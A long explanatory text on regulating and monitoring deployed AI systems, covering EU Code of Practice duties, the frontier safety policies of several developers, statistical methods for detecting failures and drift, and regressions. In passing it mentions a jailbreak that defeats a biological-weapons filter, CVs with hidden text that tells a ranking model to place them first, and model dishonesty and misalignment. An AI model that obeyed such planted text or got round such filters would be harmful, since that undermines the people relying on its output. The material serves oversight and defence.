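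The same measure requires a signatory to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to any written reasoning it produces, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need the version with the fewest safeguards because, if a model only refuses, they cannot tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or is declining to use it. The signatory may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. The measure exempts a model that the signatory can show to be "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It also sets no minimum for "an adequate number", so a company could comply with the wording by using very few evaluators.

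Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. This applies to deployed models as well as those still in training. The signatory judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable. It also writes its own criteria, though these must normally include measurable tiers of capability and a safety margin for testing errors and circumvented safeguards. The AI Office receives the signatory's justification and can question the reasoning, but a company that never finds its risks unacceptable does not have to withdraw a model under this measure.

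Measure 8.1 assigns responsibility for managing risk. A signatory can presume that it complies if a board committee oversees risk management and the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates. Another executive who is not responsible for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, must support and monitor them. A chief audit executive or someone in a similar role must assure the board that the arrangement is adequate. The separation matters most after release, when the head of product may have to decide whether to restrict a product whose revenue she is responsible for.

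### A worked calendar

Suppose Company A, the model developer in the hiring example, has signed the Code and releases its most capable model on 1 March. On 1 June it lets the model browse the web and send emails for users. On 20 July its staff discover that a new jailbreak gets past the model's biological weapons filter in four attempts out of ten. Before release, the best attack had worked once in two hundred attempts.

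| Date | Event | What A owes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Release | Full assessment and Model Report | Assessment before release; the AI Office has the report by 1 March |
| 1 June | New tool access | New full assessment and updated Model Report | Both complete before 1 June; the AI Office has the report within five business days of its confirmation |
| 20 July | Weakened safeguard | Measures to make the risk acceptable again; full assessment; updated Model Report; early framework assessment if the grounds apply | Measures at once; report within "a reasonable amount of time" |
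| 1 December | Six months after the June report | Updated Model Report | 1 December, or six months after the July update |
| 1 March, next year | One year after release | Framework assessment | 1 March |

Much of what follows depends on the Model Report of 1 March. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify A's decision to accept the risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A might write that its justification holds only while the filter stops at least 95% of attacks. A vague condition, such as "a significant change in the threat environment", would let A argue in July that no such change had occurred.

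Measure 7.6 requires an update when A has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Its examples include a material change in what the model can do or reach "through further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computing power the model uses while answering). Giving the model the ability to send emails very likely counts as a material change, though adding a calculator would hardly count. Because A makes this change deliberately, it must finish the assessment and the report before users get the new tools, so the team planning the June launch needs to book the evaluators in the spring.

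The July discovery is different because A did not choose it. If A wrote the 95% condition into its report, that condition has now failed and an update is clearly necessary. If not, A still has evidence that its assessment was materially inaccurate, which is another listed ground for an update. Measure 4.2 requires A to address the risk before completing the paperwork, for instance by limiting biology questions to vetted users while it repairs the filter. The Code also gives a material loss in a safeguard's effectiveness as an example of grounds for an early framework assessment. If anyone has already used the jailbreak to cause serious harm, the separate incident deadlines in Commitment 9 apply, and these are measured in days.

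A should be free to install the stricter filter immediately, although the rule on deliberate changes could be read as requiring A to finish a new report before releasing the repair. The weakness triggered the update, and a stricter filter does not undermine the case for the model's safety. A repair that retrains the whole model is harder to classify, because the training may change other abilities too.

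The six-month report applies only to a signatory's most capable models. The Code does not expressly set when the six months begin. One of its exceptions refers to changes since the signatory "last provided" a report, which suggests that each update starts a new six-month period. On this reading, A has no report due on 1 September, and its next is due on 1 December, six months after the June report. If A delivers its July update on 10 August, the next due date moves to 10 February. A strict regulator might count from release instead, so A would do well to ask.

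A may skip the six-month report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last one, if A will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. Once A releases a successor, the old model may drop out of the "most capable" group and no longer need a regular report, even if a thousand products like B's still run on it. A must still update the old model's report when an event undermines the justification.

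A may send a report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers A to be acting in good faith and A immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The deadline for the assessment does not change.

### OpenAI's version of the six-month report

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as a public summary of the framework it maintains under the Code, so the full framework may be stricter. The summary is also OpenAI's legal framework in California. The summary's passage on Model Reports closely follows Measure 7.6, with some important changes.

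Under the Code, a signatory will give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and access "have not changed". OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the report every six months. It considers an update unnecessary if the capabilities "have not materially changed", and its exception does not mention tendencies or access.

Suppose that in September a developer adjusts its model so that it carries out risky instructions without first asking the user to confirm. The model has gained no capabilities since August, but it now tends to behave differently. The Code would require the next six-month report unless another exception applied, while OpenAI's wording would let the company decide that capabilities had not materially changed and send no report.

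The word "materially" also weakens a check on the company's judgement. The Code already applies a materiality test to updates triggered by events, and the six-month report shows the AI Office any changes the company judged too small to report under that test. If the company applies the same test to the six-month report, one mistaken judgement can keep a change out of both the update and the report.

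The Code's version seems better, though OpenAI's wording has some merit. Developers adjust hosted models constantly, so an exception for models that "have not changed" may almost never apply, and a full report on a trivial adjustment would waste the company's time and the AI Office's. But the Code lets signatories reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so a report on a model that has barely changed should take little work. As a signatory, OpenAI remains committed to the Code's version whatever its own summary contains. In California, however, the attorney general can enforce the published framework rather than the Code, and OpenAI could comply with this passage there by holding a meeting twice a year.

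The framework is more definite elsewhere. OpenAI will assess the whole framework at least once every 12 months and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may well be right, but protection against this risk then depends largely on monitoring for which the framework sets no interval.

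### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy has simpler timing rules than the Code. A Risk Report must cover every model the company has publicly deployed as of a stated date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in an earlier report. Old models stay in scope as long as they are publicly available, and Anthropic cannot skip a report even if nothing has changed.

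The triggers for publishing between reports are narrower. Anthropic will publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It will also do so within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or from misalignment, meaning harmful aims of the model's own. A weakened safeguard like the one in the July example would not trigger a separate analysis. The policy commits Anthropic to keep its safeguards in line with what a Risk Report describes "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. Anthropic can therefore comply by explaining a lapse some months later. It commits more firmly to maintaining equally or more robust protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, though it declines to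 guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting.

Outside review is mostly an aspiration. Anthropic "will work toward" comprehensive public review of its reports, but it must obtain a full review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if Anthropic's own senior officials, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) decide that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The Trust can also demand a review at any time and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company.

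Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), reports that Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

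Whether this makes outside review compulsory depends on how strictly the policy's wording is read. The policy requires review of reports that cover highly capable *models*, but Anthropic's determination concerned its overall rate of progress. A company that wanted to avoid review could argue that no existing model had met the threshold. The rule's purpose, however, favors requiring review, since outsiders have most reason to check a company's reasoning when it believes its research is accelerating sharply.

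Anthropic had already allowed an outside review. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed that one section. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. The disagreement shows why the review was useful, because the duty to obtain a review depends on the judgement of whether the models have crossed the threshold.

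### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. If a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards, the company would have had to stop until it had better ones. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped this commitment.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and its current policy states that it "cannot commit" to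 following the recommendations on its own.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with conditional promises. If it has developed or is about to develop a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their level of protection and delay if necessary. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. Outsiders will know even less, so in practice nobody could show that Anthropic had broken a promise to delay.

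*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is cautiously favourable. GovAI values the Risk Reports and the Roadmap for their transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company would not keep, but its final verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

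GovAI is right that an empty pledge has little value, and a customer or government that relied on one could be worse off than with none. But an unconditional pledge also gives employees, journalists and regulators something definite to point to when commercial pressure is greatest, and the new conditions do not replace that. Anthropic has since slowed down without such a pledge. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to slow down at that moment, but it created no duty, and the company could have started training in November without breaking any promise to pause.

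For models on the EU market, part of the old pledge survives in the Code, which Anthropic has signed. Measure 4.2 makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue anyway. The protection is weaker than it looks because Anthropic still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it has to justify them to the AI Office.

The policy may also not be the legally binding document. A footnote in Anthropic's policy explains that the company meets the requirements of laws such as California's through separate compliance frameworks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is weaker than the main policy and contains no binding provisions on internal use. That is one critic's reading, but OpenAI makes a similar division, with a Preparedness Framework that can go beyond its legal obligations. Before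 relying on a promise, a reader should check which of a company's documents contains it and whether a regulator can enforce that document.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework on "critical capability levels", points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Under the third version, of September 2025, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached a relevant level. For some advanced research abilities, it extends the review to large-scale internal use. The February 2025 version added a step after release, in which the company would update the safety case in response to further attacks by its testers and new thinking about threats. The company said only that it might update the safeguards as well, and it set no interval for this step.

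xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, made a thinner promise in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. As a condition for deployment, it undertook to keep its model's rate of dishonesty below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure. This is easy to check, which is more than one can say for most of the promises above. But a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. A precise standard helps only if the level is high enough to protect someone.

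### Severe risks and ordinary faults

All these documents deal with severe risks. OpenAI's definition of them uses much the same figures for deaths and damage as California's law. Anthropic's policy concerns harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has more than sixty pages on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

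Such a policy would not have imposed any special duty when faults worsened Claude's answers in August 2025, or when a silent model change pushed parents down the ranking in the hiring example. The Code comes slightly closer to covering these cases, because it suggests user feedback as a monitoring method and a decline in ability could make a six-month report due. But signatories collect that feedback to check whether systemic risks remain acceptable, and a model that becomes worse at reading CVs may even appear slightly safer by that measure.

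Company B would also learn little from A's reports. The unredacted version goes to the AI Office, and the Code requires A to publish only a summary, and only where necessary.

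## Measuring reliability in use

As part of its monitoring duty under Article 72 of the AI Act, Company B has to measure whether its CV-ranking product still works well. It first has to decide what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, stated conditions of use, and evidence from the exact configuration in service. B might define a serious failure as a score based on another applicant's record, or on qualifications that appear nowhere in the CV. It might limit its claim to retail jobs and to CVs in Dutch, French or English. If the product cannot read a scanned CV and passes it to a recruiter, B should count that as a success, because handing over cases it cannot process is part of working reliably.

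B must also record exposure, which is how much people used the product, counted in sessions. A session is the processing of one CV, from upload to score. Twelve serious failures in a month are a bad result over 2,000 sessions and a much better one over two million.

### What to monitor

In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-4). It divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column apply them to B's product.

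| Category | Question | What B could measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Functionality** | Does the system still work as intended? | Agreement between its rankings and those of experienced recruiters |
| **Operation** | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Errors, delays and differences between servers |
| **Human factors** | How do people and the system work together? | How often recruiters overrule a ranking, and how long they look before accepting it |
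| **Security** | Where is the system open to attack or misuse? | CVs with hidden text that instructs the model to rank them first |
| **Compliance** | Does the system meet laws, standards and other rules? | Share of employers that tell applicants about the product |
| **Large-scale impacts** | What are its wider effects on people? | Whether every employer that uses the product turns away the same applicants |

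The agency held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal officials, 26 outside experts and 157 members of its AI Consortium. (The document gives the total as over 250, though these figures add up to 216.) Its staff also collected 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the findings by theme. The workshops were not recorded, so the quotations come from notes. The result is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show how often monitoring fails or which methods work best.

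Practitioners most wanted trusted standards for methods and tools. They often had no baseline from release and no agreed threshold for action. They also lacked reliable reference answers to check outputs against, and their logs were scattered across many machines. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor among the open questions.

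Human factors produced the longest list of gaps, and made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* explains part of the problem by noting that most current monitoring consists of automated statistical tests, such as a monthly error rate, which can miss how people use a system. If recruiters stop reading after the thirtieth name, a small ranking error that moves a candidate below that point becomes a rejection, although B's measured accuracy has not changed.

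### Rerunning a fixed test

The cheapest method is to keep a set of cases with known answers and run them through the live product at regular intervals. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the score must come from the system or from chance. The method suits products built on hosted models. It cannot detect a change in the applicants, and the cases become less representative as real CVs change. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that evidence of robustness to one kind of disturbance does not carry over to every other kind and can go out of date after deployment.

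The best-known study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), covers models that are no longer current. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same questions. In one test, the models had to say whether numbers were prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 no longer worked through the problem step by step when asked to, and it answered "composite" nearly 99% of the time.

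The first version of the study tested GPT-4 only on primes, and accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the results showed a change in the model's behaviour but no loss of capability. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime", the June version almost always guessed "composite", and neither was really checking for divisors. Because the original test contained only primes, the March version's usual guess was always correct and the June version's was always wrong.

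The later result does not fully answer this objection. A model that always guessed "prime" would score only 50% on the balanced set, not 84%, but the choice of composite numbers may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random. In the range they used, about two-thirds of composite numbers end in an even digit or a 5. A model that labelled those numbers composite from the last digit and called everything else prime would score about 84%. This does not prove that GPT-4 worked that way, but it makes the balanced test weak evidence that GPT-4 lost an ability to recognise primes.

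The distinction between capability and behaviour matters to a company that runs a product mainly when it chooses a repair. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that a change in behaviour can break software built on a model even if the capability survives. In that case, B may be able to recover the old behaviour by rewriting its instructions to the model, but if the capability is gone, B needs another model.

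The study also shows why the definition of failure has to fit how the model is used. Its programming test counted an answer as wrong if the model put ordinary text around the code. That is a real failure in a product that runs the output directly, but a trivial one for a programmer, who can delete the extra text.

### Sampling and labelling real sessions

To find out how the product treats actual applicants, B has to draw a random sample of real sessions and have people label each one as a success or a failure. This is difficult because serious failures are rare.

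Suppose one session in 1,000 fails, and B wants to know if the rate doubles. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a two-sided test at the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (80% power). If p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one, the number of sessions it must label in each period is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

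With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500 sessions per period. B would expect to find about 24 failures in the first period and 47 in the second. At five minutes per session, labelling one period would take nearly 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. Detecting a rise in a more common fault, from 10% to 20% of sessions, takes only about 200 labelled sessions per period.

If B labels n sessions and finds no failures, it can put an upper limit on the failure rate. When the true rate is p, the chance of n sessions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, which is one failure in 100 sessions after 300 clean sessions and one in 1,000 after 3,000. The bound holds only if the sessions are a random sample, they fail independently, and the labellers catch every failure.

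A second AI model can label sessions much more cheaply than people can, but its false flags can outnumber the real failures when failures are rare. If 47 of 23,500 sessions are real failures and the model wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, it will produce about 235 false flags. People can recheck the flagged sessions to remove the false flags, but they will not see the failures the model missed.

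Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's errors in both directions. B has the judge label many sessions and has people label a small random sample of the same kind. B then adjusts the judge's overall result by the average difference between the people's labels and the judge's on the small sample. For example, suppose the judge finds faults of any severity in 3.0% of 100,000 sessions. On 1,000 sessions labelled by both, the judge finds faults in 3.1% and the people in 2.2%. The judge's rate is therefore 0.9 percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 2.1%.

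*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) adapts this technique to continuous monitoring, with a controlled rate of false alarms. The more closely the judge agrees with people, the less human labelling the technique needs. When failures are very rare, the human-labelled sample must still be large enough to include some.

### What Anthropic's evaluations missed

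Averages can also hide a fault that is severe for a few users, as they did when three infrastructure faults worsened Claude's answers in August 2025. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that checks only the final answer will then record a pass, even if a user noticed the mistake and lost time.

The faults also overlapped and affected different models. According to InfoQ (2025), the fault that corrupted output affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. As late as 12 September, an update in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models. The complaints were therefore inconsistent and did not point to a single cause.

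The first fault was hard to see while it affected few requests. Suppose that 5% of Claude's answers are normally poor and that half of the answers from the wrong servers were poor (both figures are invented). In early August, when 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers, the overall share of poor answers would have risen only to 5.36%. With the same test as before, Anthropic would have needed about 60,000 labelled answers in each period to detect this rise. At the peak, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, about 240 in each period would have been enough.

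If Anthropic had compared the two groups of servers directly, about 15 answers from each would have been enough even in early August. A developer should therefore log which server, hardware, model version and settings handled each request, and compare results across these groups and over time. Anthropic has since committed to developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

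Routing also made the failures cluster. Once a user's request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so some users got a series of bad answers while others got none. The sample-size formula assumes that sessions fail independently. If B's failures cluster by employer, 20,000 sessions from ten employers contain much less information than 20,000 from a thousand.

### Testing for drift

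Drift tests compare recent data with data from a reference period. Tests that compare only inputs need no labels, so B can run them on every CV. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but their relation to the correct answer does not, as when a hospital starts to treat older patients. In *label shift*, some outcomes become more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In *concept drift*, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, for instance after a new medical guideline.

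An input test can detect the first kind of change and sometimes gives a hint of the second, but it cannot detect pure concept drift. If a supermarket replaces its cashiers with self-service tills, years of cashier experience may stop predicting who will do the job well. The CVs look the same, so only new labels will show that the rankings have become worse.

The choice of test depends on the data. For a single number such as the length of a CV, B can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For whole texts, B can turn each CV into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and compare the two sets with a method such as maximum mean discrepancy. Tests on such long lists need many more samples.

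More data can make a drift alarm less useful. At the 5% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags a gap of about 9 percentage points when each sample has 500 CVs, but with a million in each, it flags a gap of 0.2 points, which almost certainly does not matter. Many larger shifts are also harmless. For example, the jump in sepsis alerts during COVID-19 did not by itself show that the program had become less accurate.

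For this reason, Dolin and colleagues propose testing in stages. A hospital would first test whether the data had changed. If so, it would test whether performance had fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance, and then look for the patients most affected. Each test would have a stated error rate, so an inspector could check the reasoning as well as the conclusion. They consider this easier to audit than a model that updates itself continuously, which leaves no fixed version to examine.

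The proposal would clearly improve on occasional manual checks, but it has two weaknesses as a general standard. Dolin and colleagues assume that the model stays the same while the data change. When Company A silently replaced the model behind B's product, the CVs did not change, so the first stage would not have detected the replacement. A product built on a hosted model therefore needs a fixed test as well. Dolin and colleagues also limit their proposal to predictive models and leave language models for future work.

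The performance test also assumes that the system is fine unless the data show otherwise. Suppose a hospital has 50 labelled patients from before and 50 from after. It uses a one-sided test at the 5% level to check whether accuracy has fallen by more than five percentage points, the most it will tolerate. If accuracy really fell from 90% to 80%, the test would miss the decline more than four times in five, and the hospital could truthfully report no significant degradation. For high-stakes uses, a regulator should instead ask for enough evidence to rule out a fall larger than the tolerance.

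### False alarms and late detection

A team that checks its figures every day will eventually see an alarming number by chance. If it runs a separate test at the 5% level on each of 20 working days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Sequential tests avoid this because they treat the daily figures as one continuing series. The same problem arises if the team tests 20 groups of applicants at once.

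A widely used method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each day, B adds the number of new failures to a running score and subtracts a fixed allowance, setting the score to zero if it would otherwise be negative: S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + failures − allowance). B investigates when the score reaches a threshold. A single bad day has little effect on the score, but the score builds up when failures stay slightly above the allowance for many days.

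Suppose B checks 1,000 sessions a day, normally finds one serious failure, and wants to detect a rise to two. An allowance of 1.5, halfway between, is reasonable. If B then finds 3, 2, 1, 4, 2 and 3 failures over six days, the score starts at 0 and moves to 1.5, 2, 1.5, 4, 4.5 and 6. With a threshold of 5, the alarm sounds on the sixth day.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a change. If failures occur independently, a threshold of 3 detects a doubling after about six days on average, but gives a false alarm about every 53 days. A threshold of 5 takes nine or ten days, with a false alarm about once in nine months. Both are faster than comparing two periods, which at 1,000 sessions a day would need more than three weeks of new data. But CUSUM depends on knowing the normal rate, which is another reason for B to start measuring early.

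The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If an alarm only requires an engineer to read 50 sessions, B can tolerate one every few weeks. If it suspends hiring at forty supermarkets, B needs stronger evidence. B can set a lower threshold for starting an investigation and a higher one for a pause. It should not raise a threshold simply because staff have started to ignore the alarms, since the checks may be poor or nobody may have time to respond.

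These methods are too slow to catch some failures. A fault that affects every session, like the code update that changed Grok's behaviour for 16 hours, needs a short fixed test that runs every few minutes. B can choose the interval for each check based on how many people a fault could harm before the next one, and whether B could still put things right for them.

### User reports and private data

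Users sometimes notice failures that no test was designed to detect, as they did with Claude in August 2025. But user reports are a poor measure of how often a system fails. Participants in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy. In hiring, applicants harmed by a bad ranking never see it, so they can't report it.

B should therefore treat reports as leads. It can track the number of reports per 10,000 sessions, group them by date, version and customer, and take a random sample of sessions when a group grows. Reports may fall because the product has improved or because users have given up reporting.

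Investigating a report usually means reading what the user and the system wrote, which can intrude on people's privacy. Anthropic's internal controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company acknowledges that these limits protected its users but made the August faults harder to find and reproduce. Rao and colleagues describe the same conflict more broadly: logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid sharing. Even a record without a name can identify someone through its times and details.

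Aggregate tools are less intrusive because they report patterns across many conversations instead of individual ones, but they also lose detail. A summary may show that 4% of sessions involve career breaks, but B may have to read a particular CV to see that the product mistook parental leave for unemployment.

B can do a good deal without reading private data, such as running its fixed tests on invented CVs and measuring errors, delays and changes in scores. When it needs real sessions, it can take a small random sample, remove names and contact details, let only a few trained labellers see it, and delete the copies after a set period. It should not rely only on people who volunteer their data, because they may differ from everyone else. If an employer doesn't allow B to see any sessions, their contract should require the employer to label a sample itself and send B the counts, so that someone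 is checking.

### A measure of maturity

A failure rate describes how reliable a system is now. To see whether it is becoming more reliable, engineers use reliability growth models. A common one is N(t) = λtᵝ, where N(t) is the total number of failures after an amount of use t, λ sets the scale, and β describes the trend. If β is 1, failures continue at a constant rate. If β is below 1, they are becoming rarer, and if it is above 1, they are becoming more frequent.

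Suppose B's product has had 40 serious failures by its 100,000th session and 60 by its 200,000th. Dividing one equation by the other removes λ:

β = ln(60/40) / ln(200,000/100,000) ≈ 0.585

The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, βN(t)/t. Here that is 0.585 × 60 / 200,000, or about 1.75 failures per 10,000 sessions. The average since release is 3 per 10,000, so publishing only the average would make the current product look worse than it is. If β were above 1, the average would make it look better than it is. The model also predicts about 16 failures in the next 100,000 sessions, which B can check. With real data, B should use the session number of every failure, since a curve of this kind can fit any two points perfectly.

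The model can be badly wrong when the users change. For example, the product might fail on 10 in 10,000 complicated CVs and 1 in 10,000 simple ones. In the first 100,000 sessions, a third of the CVs are complicated. Then B wins several customers with simple vacancies, and the share of complicated CVs falls to a ninth in the next 100,000 sessions. The product will have about 40 failures in the first period and 20 in the second, as in the example above, and β will again be 0.585, even though B has not repaired any faults. Separate curves for simple and complicated CVs would show this.

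New versions cause a similar problem. A smooth curve describes one system that gradually improves as people repair it. If B moves to another model, the product will have new faults that nobody has had time to find, and the old curve is little help in estimating them. B should start a new count and keep the old one for comparison. It should also check that its staff are still looking for faults as hard as before, because a cut in the labelling budget can reduce the number they find and make the product seem more reliable.

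Random clustering can also look like a trend. Pan and colleagues examined 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. They related the counts for four companies to the miles driven. On a simple model, Waymo's rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but its events varied more from month to month than expected under that model. After correcting for this, the researchers could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change. They could still distinguish the declines at Cruise and Pony AI from no change after the correction.

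A β below 1 is therefore good evidence of growing maturity only if the mix of users, the version and the effort to find failures have stayed much the same. B should also keep a list that links each failure to its cause and each cause to a repair. If the failure rate falls but the list contains no repairs, something other than the removal of faults caused the fall.

### How common monitoring is

The most quoted figure on how many developers do this work comes from medicine. Dolin and colleagues write that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They cite an October 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, which covered 692 devices the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023.

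The review covered only the public summaries of the FDA's decisions and found that 9.0% contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on the market. A manufacturer might monitor its device every week without mentioning it in that document, and a plan to collect complaints might not count as a prospective study. The figure is good evidence that the public record rarely shows how a device will be monitored, but it does not establish that 91% of manufacturers do no monitoring.

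Records of harm are also inconclusive evidence of reliability. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of adverse events for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than those for other devices that took the same route to market. The AI devices may be safer, but weak monitoring would also produce low rates, because a missed tumour on a scan looks like an ordinary human oversight unless someone later compares the software's output with the diagnosis.

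The FDA has since asked for more in draft guidance from 2025, which *From Bench to Bedside* quotes as advising that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The draft is not binding, and a plan alone does not show that monitoring is taking place. A hospital that wants to know whether its supplier monitors a device should ask for last month's results, the number of labelled cases behind them, and the smallest decline in performance the monitoring could have detected.

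## Updating a deployed system without making it worse

Developers usually fix the faults they find through monitoring by updating the system. An update can also cause a *regression*, in which something that worked before stops working. Regressions are common even in updates that improve a system on average, so developers have to check for them separately and be ready to restore the old version.

### What can change under the same name

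A model's name identifies, at most, its weights. Users' experience also depends on the system prompt (instructions the model receives before every conversation), the tools the model can use, its reasoning effort (how long it works on a problem before answering), the software that runs it, and the filters around it. A developer can change any of these without changing the name.

| What changes | How it can go wrong | What to test again |
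|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Further training on user ratings makes the model flatter people | Everything |
| **System prompt** | An instruction to be brief makes a programming tool less capable | The main tasks, on each model that receives the prompt |
| **Tools** | A calendar tool starts to return dates in a different format | Whole tasks that use the tool |
| **Reasoning effort** | Shorter reasoning saves time but leads to more mistakes | Hard tasks, waiting time and cost |
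| **Serving software** | A routing error sends requests to the wrong servers | The same requests on every type of server |
| **Filters** | A stricter filter blocks a nurse's question about overdoses | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as well as harmful ones |

Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. Changes can interact, so developers have to test the whole system as well as each change by itself.

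Outsiders often can't tell whether a deployed system has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to several Claude models through the ordinary web interface, three to five times each. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next. They took this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. This is weak evidence, because they also found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another. A dated list of changes from the provider would have helped settle whether the system had changed.

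### How an average hides regressions

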